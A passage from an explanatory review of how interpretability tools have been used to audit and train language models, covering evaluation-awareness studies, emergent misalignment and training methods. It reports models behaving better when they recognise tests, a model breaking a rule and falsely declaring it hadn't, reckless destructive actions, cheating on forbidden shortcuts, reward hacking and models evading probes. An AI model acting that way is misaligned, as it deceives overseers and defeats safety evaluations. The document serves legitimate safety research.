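| Transcript and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and the NLA and SAE made Gemini considerably worse. The result was the same on a second target model, Qwen3-8B, and with more or fewer queries. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimizing the prompts and settings for each tool, but this didn't help. All four researchers had helped develop activation oracles, and three had worked on NLAs, so they had no obvious reason to want the tools to fail.

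### Why the tools did not help

The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behavior, but hardly ever described one as causing the other. Karvonen and colleagues examined 479 items in which the edit changed the behavior, and the causal link was explicit in the NLA's texts for only three (0.6%). Weaker hints appeared for 47% of these items and for 30% of those where the edit made no difference. The hints mostly repeated what the transcript already showed, and adding them to the prediction made from the transcript raised its AUROC by only 0.001.

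The predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, did use the tools' output, and this sometimes improved its predictions. In one case, a user asked Gemma for a small model to build a chatbot with, and Gemma recommended MiniLM, which can't generate text. The predictor had to estimate the probability that Gemma would change its recommendation if the user added that the chatbot must reply in natural language. The NLA's texts contained no sign that Gemma distinguished models that write text from models that don't, so the predictor lowered its estimate from 0.50 to 0.25. The edit did not change Gemma's recommendation.

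In another case, a user asked what kinds of goals streamers on Twitch set, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc" that the user hadn't mentioned. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated software tool in the prompt. Given only the transcript, Opus correctly predicted that changing the default would probably change the behavior. Opus changed its answer after reading the NLA's texts, which suggested that Gemma was listing famous streamers.

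On balance, the tools made Opus more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. With the NLA, its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that had an effect and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't. A predictor that started answering "no effect" more often without any evidence for doing so would show much the same pattern.

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their study. They allowed only tools that read activations, because a predictor that could edit the prompt or steer the model would in effect be running the experiment whose result it was supposed to predict. This rule excludes the interventions that researchers normally use to test causes. The highest possible score is also unknown, since some edits may have unforeseeable effects. And the task is only a proxy for real audits, because anyone with access to the model could simply try the edit. The researchers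 argue that real audits involve similar questions whose answers nobody can check, so a tool that fails at this task deserves less trust in an audit.

That argument is reasonable, but the test also favors reading the transcript. Every cause it covers is in the prompt, where a careful reader can see it, so a tool would score no better for tracing a behavior to faulty training data. The predictors were also much more capable than the models they were predicting, an advantage that a developer auditing its best model doesn't have. The study is strong evidence that today's activation-reading tools add little when the cause is visible in the text, but weaker evidence about causes that aren't visible there.

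### Testing whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved well because it recognized the tests

Developers have used interpretability in audits of their own models mostly to study evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test will look safer than it is. The problem became prominent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Apollo Research, an outside group that tested the model, said it could not rule out that the model's low rate of deception was "at least partially driven by its evaluation awareness" (Fortune, 2025).

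Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes an attempt to measure the effect, in which the main test used 100 invented scenarios designed to elicit misbehavior, such as deleting evidence against the model. Sonnet 4.5 took no misaligned action, but more than 80% of the time it wrote that the situation looked like a test.

To find directions related to this awareness, the auditors trained an SAE and compared the final model with an earlier version. They chose ten SAE features. One of those that had become more active on these scenarios responds to fake or suspicious content. The auditors also made four vectors by subtracting the activations for one sentence from those for another, such as "The following is a real scenario" from "The following is a fictional scenario". They then steered the model away from each direction and repeated the tests.

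| Scenarios | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 steered away from awareness | Claude Sonnet 4, unsteered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented temptations | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the direction | About 11% |
| Research sabotage | 0% | Up to a few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 0% | 0% | – |

Every direction reduced how often the model mentioned being tested, but only some produced misaligned actions in the main test, mostly at rates of 1 to 5%. The 8–9% rate is the highest result from 14 directions, at strengths the auditors had tuned to maximize the effects, so it probably overstates the typical effect. The directions clearly had some effect, though, because the model took no misaligned actions when the auditors steered with ten random SAE features at the same strength.

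The steering may have weakened the model's suspicion that it was in a test or its ability to think the situation through, and the results do not show which. In one example, the steered model worked through its routine tasks and then deleted incriminating files without discussing whether it should. Anthropic also couldn't rule out that some of the steering directions mixed awareness of tests with a tendency to behave well. In an analysis of an earlier version of the model without steering, the features' activity only weakly predicted which responses would be misaligned.

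Even so, this is one of the better uses of interpretability on a released model, because it let Anthropic conclude that awareness explained part of the good behavior but probably not all of it. The audit couldn't show how often Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves in real use, which is what a developer most wants to know. It also didn't show that the SAE was necessary, since the four subtraction vectors are much simpler and one of them led to the deleted files.

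### Measuring awareness that a model does not mention

Counting how often a model mentions being tested measures its awareness of tests only if the model says what it suspects. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite results from the UK's AI Security Institute. When the institute asked models after an interaction whether it had been a test, Claude Opus 4.6 recognized tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 raised the possibility unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0%. A developer who looked only at unprompted mentions would have concluded that awareness was falling.

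Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to look for unspoken awareness of being tested in Opus 4.6. They took 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and had a language model judge whether the NLA's text for each token referred to a test. If any of the 50 did, they counted the response as aware. More than 5% of responses counted as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test. The measure also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

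Nobody can observe what Opus 4.6 believed, so the researchers made three indirect checks:

- **Tests against real use.** The measure was generally higher on evaluations than on records of ordinary use.
- **Steering.** On six evaluations, the measure rose when they steered the model toward a representation of being tested and fell when they steered it away.
- **More realistic prompts.** They had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations, for example by turning a multiple-choice chemistry question into a message from someone in a laboratory. The measure fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the differences were small enough to be chance.

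All three results came out as predicted, but each has another possible explanation. The NLA's text for one exam question described it as a "complex GPQA-style question", after a well-known benchmark. A model can recognize an exam's format without concluding that it is being tested, and rewriting the prompt removes both the format and the reason for suspicion. The judge was supposed to ignore descriptions of format, and it agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of the texts they graded by hand, but the distinction is subtle. Steering puts the idea of a test into the activations, so that check shows that the NLA can detect the idea when it is present, but doesn't show that it was present before steering.

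The percentages also depend on how many tokens the researchers sample. If 2% of a response's tokens would produce a text about testing, and the tokens are independent, sampling 50 tokens gives a 64% chance of counting the response as aware, while sampling 10 gives an 18% chance. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions. On a test that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, the measure also found less awareness than the model openly stated, probably because the statements took up a small part of long responses.

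### A test case with a label

Donnelly and colleagues wanted a record of when a model recognizes a test, so they trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it did, and to say nothing about tests in its reasoning. They then checked whether white-box tools could predict the sign from activations recorded before it appeared. Ten probes, 22 readouts from the Jacobian lens (a refinement of the logit lens) and activation oracles all did poorly. At the position where the tools worked best, the median AUROC across four datasets was 0.66 for the best probe, 0.72 for the best lens readout and 0.63 for the best version of the activation oracles, where 0.5 is chance. These figures are slightly inflated because the researchers picked the best versions after seeing the results. They did not test an NLA.

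The section sign seems to mean something narrower than suspicion of a safety test, which makes this result less worrying for the measurements on released models. The model added the sign to 99.7% of its answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but to only 5.0% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. Its use of the sign correlated with the original model's remarks that a question was exam-style (τ = 0.42), but not with its suspicions about the purpose of a request (τ = −0.09). A probe for suspicion about a request's purpose could therefore work correctly and still fail this test. The model is also a model organism, so the doubts about narrow fine-tuning apply to it too.

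### Newer Claude models

Later system cards contain more measurements of this kind. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026, it reported that the model's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, and that this had only modest effects on its behavior so far.

For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored the findings from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports that 43% of transcripts reached that score, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The post objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of how awareness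 changed the model's behavior. This is a serious gap, because the scores don't show whether the model would have behaved worse without that awareness.

A simpler experiment addresses that question without access to the model's internals. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), another LessWrong post, measured how often Claude models took a tempting but forbidden shortcut in one task. Adding a line to the prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior reduced Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

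The post calls its findings very tentative, and they come from one task. Telling a model about a test also doesn't show how often it would suspect one unprompted. Still, the experiment estimates the direction and size of an effect, which cheema found missing from the white-box results. The post tested only one added line because such measurements require a lot of resources, but the experiment is an obvious baseline for steering experiments like those on Sonnet 4.5.

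### What a model represents when it misbehaves

Auditors have also used interpretability to investigate specific misbehavior. Claude Mythos Preview used a macro in a programming task after developers had told it not to, and added a line to its code declaring that it hadn't. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the NLA's texts described the line as a way to mislead whoever was grading the task, although the model had written nothing to that effect. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that interpretability analyses indicated it was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive.

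Findings like these could affect what a developer does next, since a model that misunderstands a rule needs different training from one that knowingly breaks it. They are hard to confirm because the code or action looks the same in either case.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to test one such reading in an artificial setting. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while a line in the system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the NLA's texts did. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in those texts and turned the change into a steering vector, the model gave odd numbers much more often. A random vector had less effect. This is fairly good evidence that the NLA had described something driving the answer. However, the behavior depended on small details of the prompt and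 did not seem to appear at all in the public version of the model.

### Could auditors have guessed the causes?

Defenders of these tools can accept that the readings are unreliable and still value them as a source of hypotheses, which is how Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using NLAs. They argue that investigators start an audit with only vague ideas about why a model did something, and that it is hard to ask the right question about a cause nobody has thought of.

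The language-switching fault in Opus 4.6 is their best example. In one conversation that ended in Russian, the NLA's texts referred to Russian before the user had mentioned vodka, the only plausible clue. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". In all five conversations they studied, each with a different language, the texts mentioned the eventual language well before the model used it and rarely mentioned other foreign languages. This pattern led the researchers to the training examples in which only the prompt had been translated.

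Karvonen and colleagues doubt that the tool was needed to think of this. They described four behaviors from the NLA study to two older Claude models, without giving the causes, and asked each model for its five best hypotheses about the cause of each. They repeated this ten times per model. The table shows how often the cause found with the NLA was the model's first guess and how often it was among the first three.

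| Behavior | Opus 4.1: first guess | Opus 4.1: first three | Opus 4.5: first guess | Opus 4.5: first three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering in the wrong language | 9/10 | 10/10 | 3/10 | 6/10 |
| Ignoring a calculator's wrong result | 10/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| Choosing a rhyme in advance | 2/10 | 8/10 | 7/10 | 10/10 |
| Repeating an answer its own reasoning contradicts | 10/10 | 10/10 | 6/10 | 10/10 |

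Both models finished training before the NLA study appeared, so they can't have learned the answers from it. But the people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes and may have picked out the relevant details without meaning to, which would make the causes easier to guess than they are for an investigator with a puzzling transcript. Still, the objection clearly holds for the last behavior in the table. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say they already suspected the model had memorized the problem with a wrong answer, and used the NLA to look into it.

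If hypotheses are this easy to generate, a tool is more useful for choosing between them. For example, researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 when the right answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. It might have been deceiving the user or trusting its own arithmetic. The NLA's texts suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it used the calculator, and they referred to deception only at the moment of answering. A circuit analysis also found that the model's own answer had outweighed the calculator's. Choosing between hypotheses is a plausible use of the NLA, but it gave no uplift on CHIVE, which tests that ability directly.

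Karvonen and colleagues accept that tools may be more useful for finding behavior that no one has noticed, for example by scanning many transcripts for unusual readings. Guessing can't replace a tool there, because there is no known behavior to explain yet. NLAs are currently poorly suited to scanning because they generate about 500 tokens for each activation they describe. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to run them on every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens, and transcripts in real audits are often longer. SAEs might need little enough compute to scan at that scale.

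## Has interpretability been used to train better-behaved or more capable models?

Besides auditing finished models, developers can use interpretability to guide training based on a model's internal features. Several such methods have substantially reduced bad behavior. Most have a simpler alternative that changes only the training data or the prompt and often works about as well.

### The persona features behind emergent misalignment

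Much of this research concerns emergent misalignment, the broad misbehavior that can follow training on a narrow task. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice about a single subject, such as car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

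To find out what had changed, they trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 2.1 million features and used it to compare GPT-4o's activations on 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning. They picked 1,000 features that had become more active, added each one to the original model's activations, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest, called the "toxic persona" feature, responds to speech by morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and subtracting it suppressed misbehavior in the fine-tuned models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open-weight models and traced them to web documents about villains and domination.

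The toxic persona feature might give developers an early warning of misalignment. It became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, whereas behavioral tests first found misalignment at 25% for health advice and 75% for code. However, the researchers had identified the feature by studying models they already knew were misaligned. When they ranked features without using the misalignment prompts, the toxic persona was still among the top 100, but someone would have had to recognize its importance.

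The SAE helped explain the misalignment, but ordinary fine-tuning reversed it without interpretability. Fine-tuning the insecure-code model on about 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%.

The fix may be less complete than it looks. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest chat. The models could pass the standard tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembled the original training data, for example by asking for the answer as a Python string. Mixing good and bad data had the same weakness. GPT-4o trained on 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on ordinary prompts, but 22.3% of the time with a coding template. An internal feature that identified such a model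 from ordinary prompts would have a real advantage over behavioral tests. The early-warning result makes it plausible that a feature could do this, but doesn't establish it.

### Adding a trait so that the model doesn't learn it

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic introduced persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations for traits such as evil, flattery or hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact). Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, describe how to make one. The model answers the same questions under two system prompts, one telling it to be evil and one telling it to be helpful. The researchers keep the questions on which both prompts worked, and compute

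e = average activation when evil − average activation when helpful

Subtracting e from a finished model's activations suppresses the trait. Preventative steering instead adds the vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterward:

steered activation = h + αe

where h is the original activation and α is the strength. Making the model more evil during training seems backwards, but it relieves the training of the need to do so. In an idealized case, suppose the bad examples would normally shift the activations by 5e. If the researchers supply 5e themselves, the model can fit the examples without changing its weights in that direction. When they remove the vector, the shift disappears too.

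Kaczér and colleagues compared this method with two that don't use activations. Inoculation prompting, described in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), adds a request for the bad trait to the system prompt during training and removes it afterward. The other method adds 5% more data, using good answers to which a misaligned model assigns much lower probability than an aligned model does. The table shows the percentage of Qwen2.5-7B's answers to general questions that were misaligned.

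| Training data | No defense | Persona vector | Inoculation prompt | Selected good data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.3 |
| Bad legal advice | 25.3 | 1.0 | 16.5 | 0.8 |
| Bad medical advice | 19.8 | 0.2 | 9.8 | 1.5 |
| Bad security advice | 26.3 | 1.8 | 17.9 | 1.3 |

The persona vector clearly beat the prompt on this model, although the prompt worked better on a larger one. The vector reduced misalignment by 96.6% on average, compared with 94.3% for the selected data. Each figure comes from a single training run, so this difference is only weak evidence that the vector works better than the selected data.

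The persona vector also stopped the model from learning much of what was in the data. After training on bad legal advice, the model gave misaligned answers to 22.7% of legal questions with no defense, 21.7% when trained with selected data, and 3.9% when trained with the vector. Kaczér and colleagues count this against the vector because they want a defense that companies can apply to customers' fine-tuning without blocking what the customers want to teach. The same effect would help a developer whose data contained bad advice by accident.

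Steering caused a more serious problem in reinforcement learning, where a model produces its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. On a set of mathematics problems, ordinary training raised a small model's accuracy from 66.3% to 90.7%. Training with an evil vector at strength 1 left accuracy at 66.0%, and at strength 5 accuracy fell to 38.3%. Perhaps the steered model produced too few good answers to learn from. Training with an inoculation prompt instead raised accuracy to 91.0%. Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in its own reinforcement learning, and the method reportedly cut emergent misalignment from reward hacking (earning reward by cheating) by 75 to 90%.

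A prompt works poorly, though, if the model can't or won't act out the trait. In *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026), one experiment trained a model on French text in a cipher to teach it French but not the cipher. No prompt could make the model use a cipher it had never learned. Across three experiments of this kind, inoculation prompting was among the weakest methods, while preventative steering worked in two. An inoculation prompt can also create a trigger. A model trained with one may misbehave when told "You are not a malicious, evil assistant", because the sentence resembles the training prompt.

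These are good reasons to prefer an intervention inside the model, but such an intervention doesn't require interpretability. Riché and colleagues trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to produce the bad trait, attached it during the main training, and then discarded it. They didn't need to know how the model represents the trait. Averaged over nine experiments, adapters gave the best observed trade-offs between learning the good trait and avoiding the bad one, though the margins of error were wide.

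### Side effects that capability tests miss

Developers usually check for side effects by testing general knowledge, and preventative steering does well on such tests. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) also tested whether models still refused harmful requests. They trained three models on data that encourages hallucination while steering with a hallucination vector. The table compares no steering with the strongest setting.

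| Model | Successful attacks on HarmBench, unsteered | Successful attacks, steered | Hallucination score, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |

The vector changed refusals much more than hallucination, the trait it was supposed to control. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, moved by at most 2.1 points as the researchers varied the vector's strength, so they did not reveal the change in refusals.

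This side effect was welcome. Training on the hallucination data had apparently weakened the models' refusals, and steering may mostly have prevented that damage. But steering with a flattery vector raised the rate of successful attacks on Llama from 8.2% to 11.9%, while another safety test showed a slight improvement. Each result is from one run, so the small changes could be noise. The larger drop in attacks on the Qwen models is harder to dismiss as noise.

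### Removing a concept during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, takes the opposite approach and keeps the unwanted concept out of the activations while the model trains. As Riché and colleagues describe it, the method has four steps:

1. Fine-tune the model once on the task data, and record how its activations change.
2. Break the change into a few main directions, or into SAE features.
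3. Have a person or a language model read the texts that activate each direction most, and choose the directions that represent the unwanted concept.
4. Fine-tune the original model again while removing those directions from its activations.

If the columns of a matrix Q are the chosen directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, the removal is

h ← h − QQᵀh

For example, if an activation is (3, 4) and the unwanted direction is the first axis, removing that direction gives (0, 4). Later layers receive nothing along that axis, so the model can't learn to reduce its error by relying on the concept there. After training, the developer stops removing the directions.

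This method depends on interpretation more than preventative steering does, because someone has to understand what a direction means before deciding to remove it. It doesn't need examples of correct behavior. But in the nine experiments by Riché and colleagues, it had a worse average trade-off than either inoculation prompting or preventative steering. It did slightly better than inoculation prompting on the three tasks where prompts couldn't produce the trait.

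Riché and colleagues tested a variation of the original method. They took the directions from their adapter, which had learned the bad trait from different data, rather than from a model trained on the task itself. They argue that this isolates the unwanted concept better, but it could also miss the form the concept takes in the task data.

### Probes as a reward

In *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), the interpretability company Goodfire used probes to reward a model for correcting its own false statements. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, used web search to check factual claims made by Google's Gemma-3-12B. The researchers trained one probe to find each claim in Gemma's activations and another to estimate whether the claim was false. When the second probe flagged a claim, Gemma had to keep, retract or correct it. Further probes scored the retraction or correction,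 and reinforcement learning made the high-scoring ones more likely.

The full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original Gemma. That figure has three parts:

- **The trained model.** Training made Gemma itself less likely to hallucinate, which accounts for 10 percentage points.
- **Corrections in the text.** Putting corrections into an answer as Gemma wrote it made the rest of the answer more accurate, for another 35 points.
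- **The corrected claims.** Fixing or retracting the flagged claims accounts for the remaining 13 points.

Much of the benefit came from monitoring the model while it wrote rather than from training it. Without the probes, the trained model gives only the 10-point reduction. The original Gemma, with the probes and corrections in the text but no reinforcement learning, achieved roughly 31%.

The side effects were small. The trained model made as many factual claims per answer as before, so it had not just become more cautious. Most benchmark scores barely changed, although MMLU fell from 69.2 to 67.2.

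The obvious alternative is a language model judge. Gemma's own written ratings were much worse than the probes at picking good corrections, by nearly 15 percentage points when there were 256 to choose from. Gemini would be a stronger judge, but Prasad and colleagues estimate that using it for the first 300 training steps would have cost about $344,000, compared with $3,800 for their rewards. The probes were trained on Gemini's labels, so their advantage over Gemini is cost. A small text classifier trained on the same labels would be a more demanding comparison, because it could also be cheap.

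*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compares training against probes with direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without using its internals. The researchers used harmfulness probes as the only alignment signal and updated them as the model changed. On Mistral 7B, this balanced safety and usefulness better than DPO or steering the finished model. The trained models rarely refused harmful requests and often reinterpreted them. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, a version of Llama 3 8B gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, on the grounds that "bomb" can mean delicious. This answer is harmless, but a developer would probably prefer a refusal.

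Training against an internal detector can make the detector less reliable, because the model may learn to change the activations the detector measures without changing the behavior.

### When the data can't settle the question

The advantage of using internal features is clearest when good and bad reasoning lead to the same answers throughout the training data. Suppose every photograph of a waterbird has water in the background and every photograph of a landbird has land. A classifier can get every label right by using only the background, and filtering the photographs can't help because none shows a waterbird on land or a landbird on water.

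Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, address this with a penalty on what the model relies on. They find a direction v that represents the unwanted concept, here the background, and measure ν, how much the output depends on that direction. They then train the model to minimize

task error + λ × average of ν²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The model may still represent the background but loses by using it to decide. On bird photographs with exactly this flaw, the method brought accuracy on the hardest combinations of bird and background to the highest level attainable. It also worked on chest X-rays, where an SAE helped identify the misleading concept automatically.

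They report a similar result for flattery in language models. Preference data can teach a model to flatter even when no single example does so, because the tendency is spread across the dataset. This leaves no obvious examples to filter out. Methods that changed only the data or the loss failed in this setting. Penalizing the model's reliance on flattery when it compared two answers reduced flattery in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and preserved their general abilities.

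This is the best case so far for using interpretability in training, though it comes from a company whose business is interpretability. The method also requires finding the concept's direction. A developer who does that with extra photographs of empty lakes and forests might instead use those photographs to make new training images, with waterbirds pasted onto land. The method has a larger advantage for a concept such as flattery, which is hard to transfer from one example to another.

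### Has interpretability led to more capable models?

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) disputes the common view that interpretability has not improved AI models and lists several cases in which it did. Interpretability deserves more credit in some of these cases than in others.

The oldest example is from 2013, when Zeiler and Fergus developed a way to display the image patterns that activate each part of a classifier. They found that the first layer of the leading image classifier of the time missed patterns of intermediate fineness and sampled the image too coarsely. They gave it smaller, more closely spaced filters, and accuracy improved. The finding suggested the change quite precisely, but engineers routinely vary the size and spacing of filters, so trial and error could well have led to the same design.

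The evidence that interpretability caused an improvement is stronger for register tokens. Researchers noticed that vision transformers produced abnormally large activations at a few patches of plain background. The models were apparently using these patches to store information about the whole image. When the researchers added a few blank tokens, called registers, for the models to use instead, the abnormal activations disappeared. This fix follows directly from the diagnosis, and there would have been little reason to try it otherwise. The clearest benefits were cleaner attention maps and better results on tasks that depend on them, such as finding objects without labels.

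Researchers first used induction heads, which continue a pattern from earlier in the prompt, to explain an ability that transformers already had. H3's designers then built a small test of that ability. Existing state-space models did poorly on it, so the designers gave H3, also a state-space model, components for recalling earlier tokens and comparing them. BASED, a later design, grew out of similar work on recall. In both cases the research suggested which ability to aim for, but the engineers still had to work out how to build it. They might also have found the weakness by testing how well the models copied from a prompt, without knowing which parts of a transformer do the copying.

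Potts also credits interpretability "in a broad sense" for better positional encodings, which tell a transformer the order of its tokens and help it handle long texts. Researchers found the limits of older encodings partly by studying what models had learned and partly by observing where the models failed. If all such analysis counts as interpretability, nearly every improvement in AI has involved some, and we can learn little from this example about the tools that interpretability researchers build.

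A 2025 robotics project used influence functions to discard harmful demonstrations. It is one of the recent cases where interpretability most plausibly caused the improvement, because the influence functions determined which data to remove. It is still unclear whether a simpler filter would have selected the data equally well. The strongest case from 2026 is the work by Fel and colleagues on birds and X-rays, because the penalty acts directly on the concept they identified.

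These successes are a small part of the field's output. Orgad and colleagues cite a 2024 study which found that other researchers mostly cited interpretability papers for their ideas, without crediting them with a change to training, architecture or evaluation.

### Are more capable models easier to interpret?

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more capable models are also more interpretable. If they were, developers would get more understandable models just by building better ones. The study used six vision models and 377 people. Two of the models were older and trained on labelled images, and four were foundation models, trained on broader data for general use.

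The researchers used SAEs to extract features from each model. Participants saw an artificial image that strongly activates a feature, nine photographs that also activate it, and heatmaps showing where it activates. They then clicked where they expected the feature to activate in a new photograph. A score of 50 means the click landed on a spot of average importance for the feature, and 100 means it landed on the most important spot. In a separate task, people described features in words.

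| Model | Training | Median score for locating features |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Labelled images | 86.0 |
| ViT-S (smaller) | Labelled images | 80.3 |
| CLIP | Images and text | 79.7 |
| DINOv3 | Images without labels | 79.6 |
| SigLIP | Images and text | 71.4 |
| DINOv2 | Images without labels | 71.0 |

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B, the older model of the same size. DINOv2 scored lowest on this task, yet people were most confident in their descriptions of its features, so a model can seem easier to understand than it is.

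Colin and colleagues conclude that interpretability is largely unrelated to capability, because none of its correlations with three benchmarks was statistically significant. But they tested only six models, so a correlation would have to exceed about 0.8 in magnitude to be significant. All six correlations for image classification and segmentation (dividing an image into labelled regions) were negative, between −0.48 and −0.77. These results rule out a strong tendency for better models to be more interpretable, but better models could still be less interpretable.

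Two other properties were associated with interpretability. Features that responded to a small area of an image were easier to locate and describe, and so were the features of models that group objects into broad categories as people do. Agreement with people about finer visual similarities made no clear difference.

*Does Human-Alignment Benefit Interpretability?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026) tested the effect of human alignment more directly. Alignment here means agreement with people about which images look alike, not good behavior. The study compared DINOv2 with a version fine-tuned on human judgments of image similarity. The fine-tuned version had a higher score for locating features (86.8, up from 71.2) but lower accuracy on ImageNet (77%, down from 84%).

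This seems to conflict with the six-model study, since the fine-tuning used judgments about fine similarities. A likely explanation is that fine-tuning made the features more local, which would make them easier to find but also remove context that helps the model classify. The trade-off may not be inevitable. DINOv3, whose training encourages local features, matched DINOv2's accuracy in both studies and scored somewhat higher on interpretability, though in the smaller study that difference could be due to chance.

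### Could interpretability speed up capabilities more than safety?

Some people in AI safety worry that interpretability will make AI more powerful faster than it makes AI safe. Every developer can use a discovery about why one design learns better than another, whereas a discovery that makes models safer is harder to verify and less profitable. Orgad and colleagues expect the effect these critics fear, in which interpretability narrows the range of designs worth trying and so reduces the labor and compute that progress requires.

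Potts's August 2025 assessment gives the worry some support. He could list successes in capability, but wrote that he had none to point to in safety. People noticed GPT-4o's extreme sycophancy in 2025 from its behavior. As far as the public knows, he adds, no analysis of the model's internals gave a warning or helped fix the problem.

Researchers can fairly reply that interpretability has so far contributed too little to capabilities to matter, since the design changes above brought small gains compared with more data and compute. But those who give this reply can't also promise that interpretability will soon transform model design.

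A better reply is that understanding models matters more for safety than for capability, because trial and error works less well for safety. Orgad and colleagues argue that nobody can fully establish a model's alignment without examining how it works. An insight that helps both could then still help safety more. This depends on interpretability improving safety in ways that simpler methods don't. In training, it has so far done so mainly where developers can't express what they want through data or a prompt.

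It is also hard to support this research for safety without helping developers make models more capable. Goodfire's probes reduce false statements, which makes a model both safer and more commercially useful. A developer could train similar probes to reward almost any skill that is detectable in a model's activations.

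## How should a claim that interpretability helped be tested?

Many apparent successes of interpretability tools could also be explained by something else, such as a weak baseline or a grading rule that favored the tool. A good study design rules out these explanations before anyone collects data. Most of the methods for doing this come from medical trials and need little adaptation.

### The decision and the outcome

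A test needs a decision that the tool could change. Suppose a developer is deciding whether its auditors should use an activation oracle before each release. The claim that the oracle "helps us understand the model" is too vague to test. A testable claim is that auditors find more planted faults in eight hours with the oracle than without it. Orgad and colleagues include this comparison in their definition of useful interpretability, which covers only decisions that people would not have made without the insight.

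The researchers should then choose one main outcome and write down how they will calculate it. Otherwise they can try several reasonable analyses and report the one that favors the tool, perhaps without noticing. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), which followed a plan published before its main experiment, measured how much such choices matter in circuit analysis. Conclusions had a flip rate of 0.73 across defensible analyses. Fixing the metric, the most influential choice, lowered that rate by only 0.14, so a plan has to fix the whole analysis.

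The outcome should also include false accusations. Suppose catching a fault saves the developer 20 days of work, and checking a false accusation takes two. Auditors with the oracle find five faults and make 20 false accusations, for a net saving of 5 × 20 − 20 × 2 = 60 days. Auditors without it find four faults and make two false accusations, for a net saving of 76 days, so the developer is better off without the oracle even though auditors find more faults with it.

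### A baseline with equal effort and compute

The auditors without the oracle should have the best inexpensive method available, which takes work to find. In AuditBench, for example, text completion became the best tool only after a second model wrote its prompts, so researchers who tried only the plain version would have underestimated it. A fair trial therefore gives both groups the same number of working hours to improve their methods and the same development cases to test them on.

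The methods being compared should also use equal compute. Sheshadri and colleagues limited how much each AuditBench agent could write but did not count the tools' output. An agent whose tool ran many prompts at once therefore used more compute than one that could only chat. Their results show which tool helps an agent most in an investigation of fixed length, but not which helps most for a fixed amount of compute.

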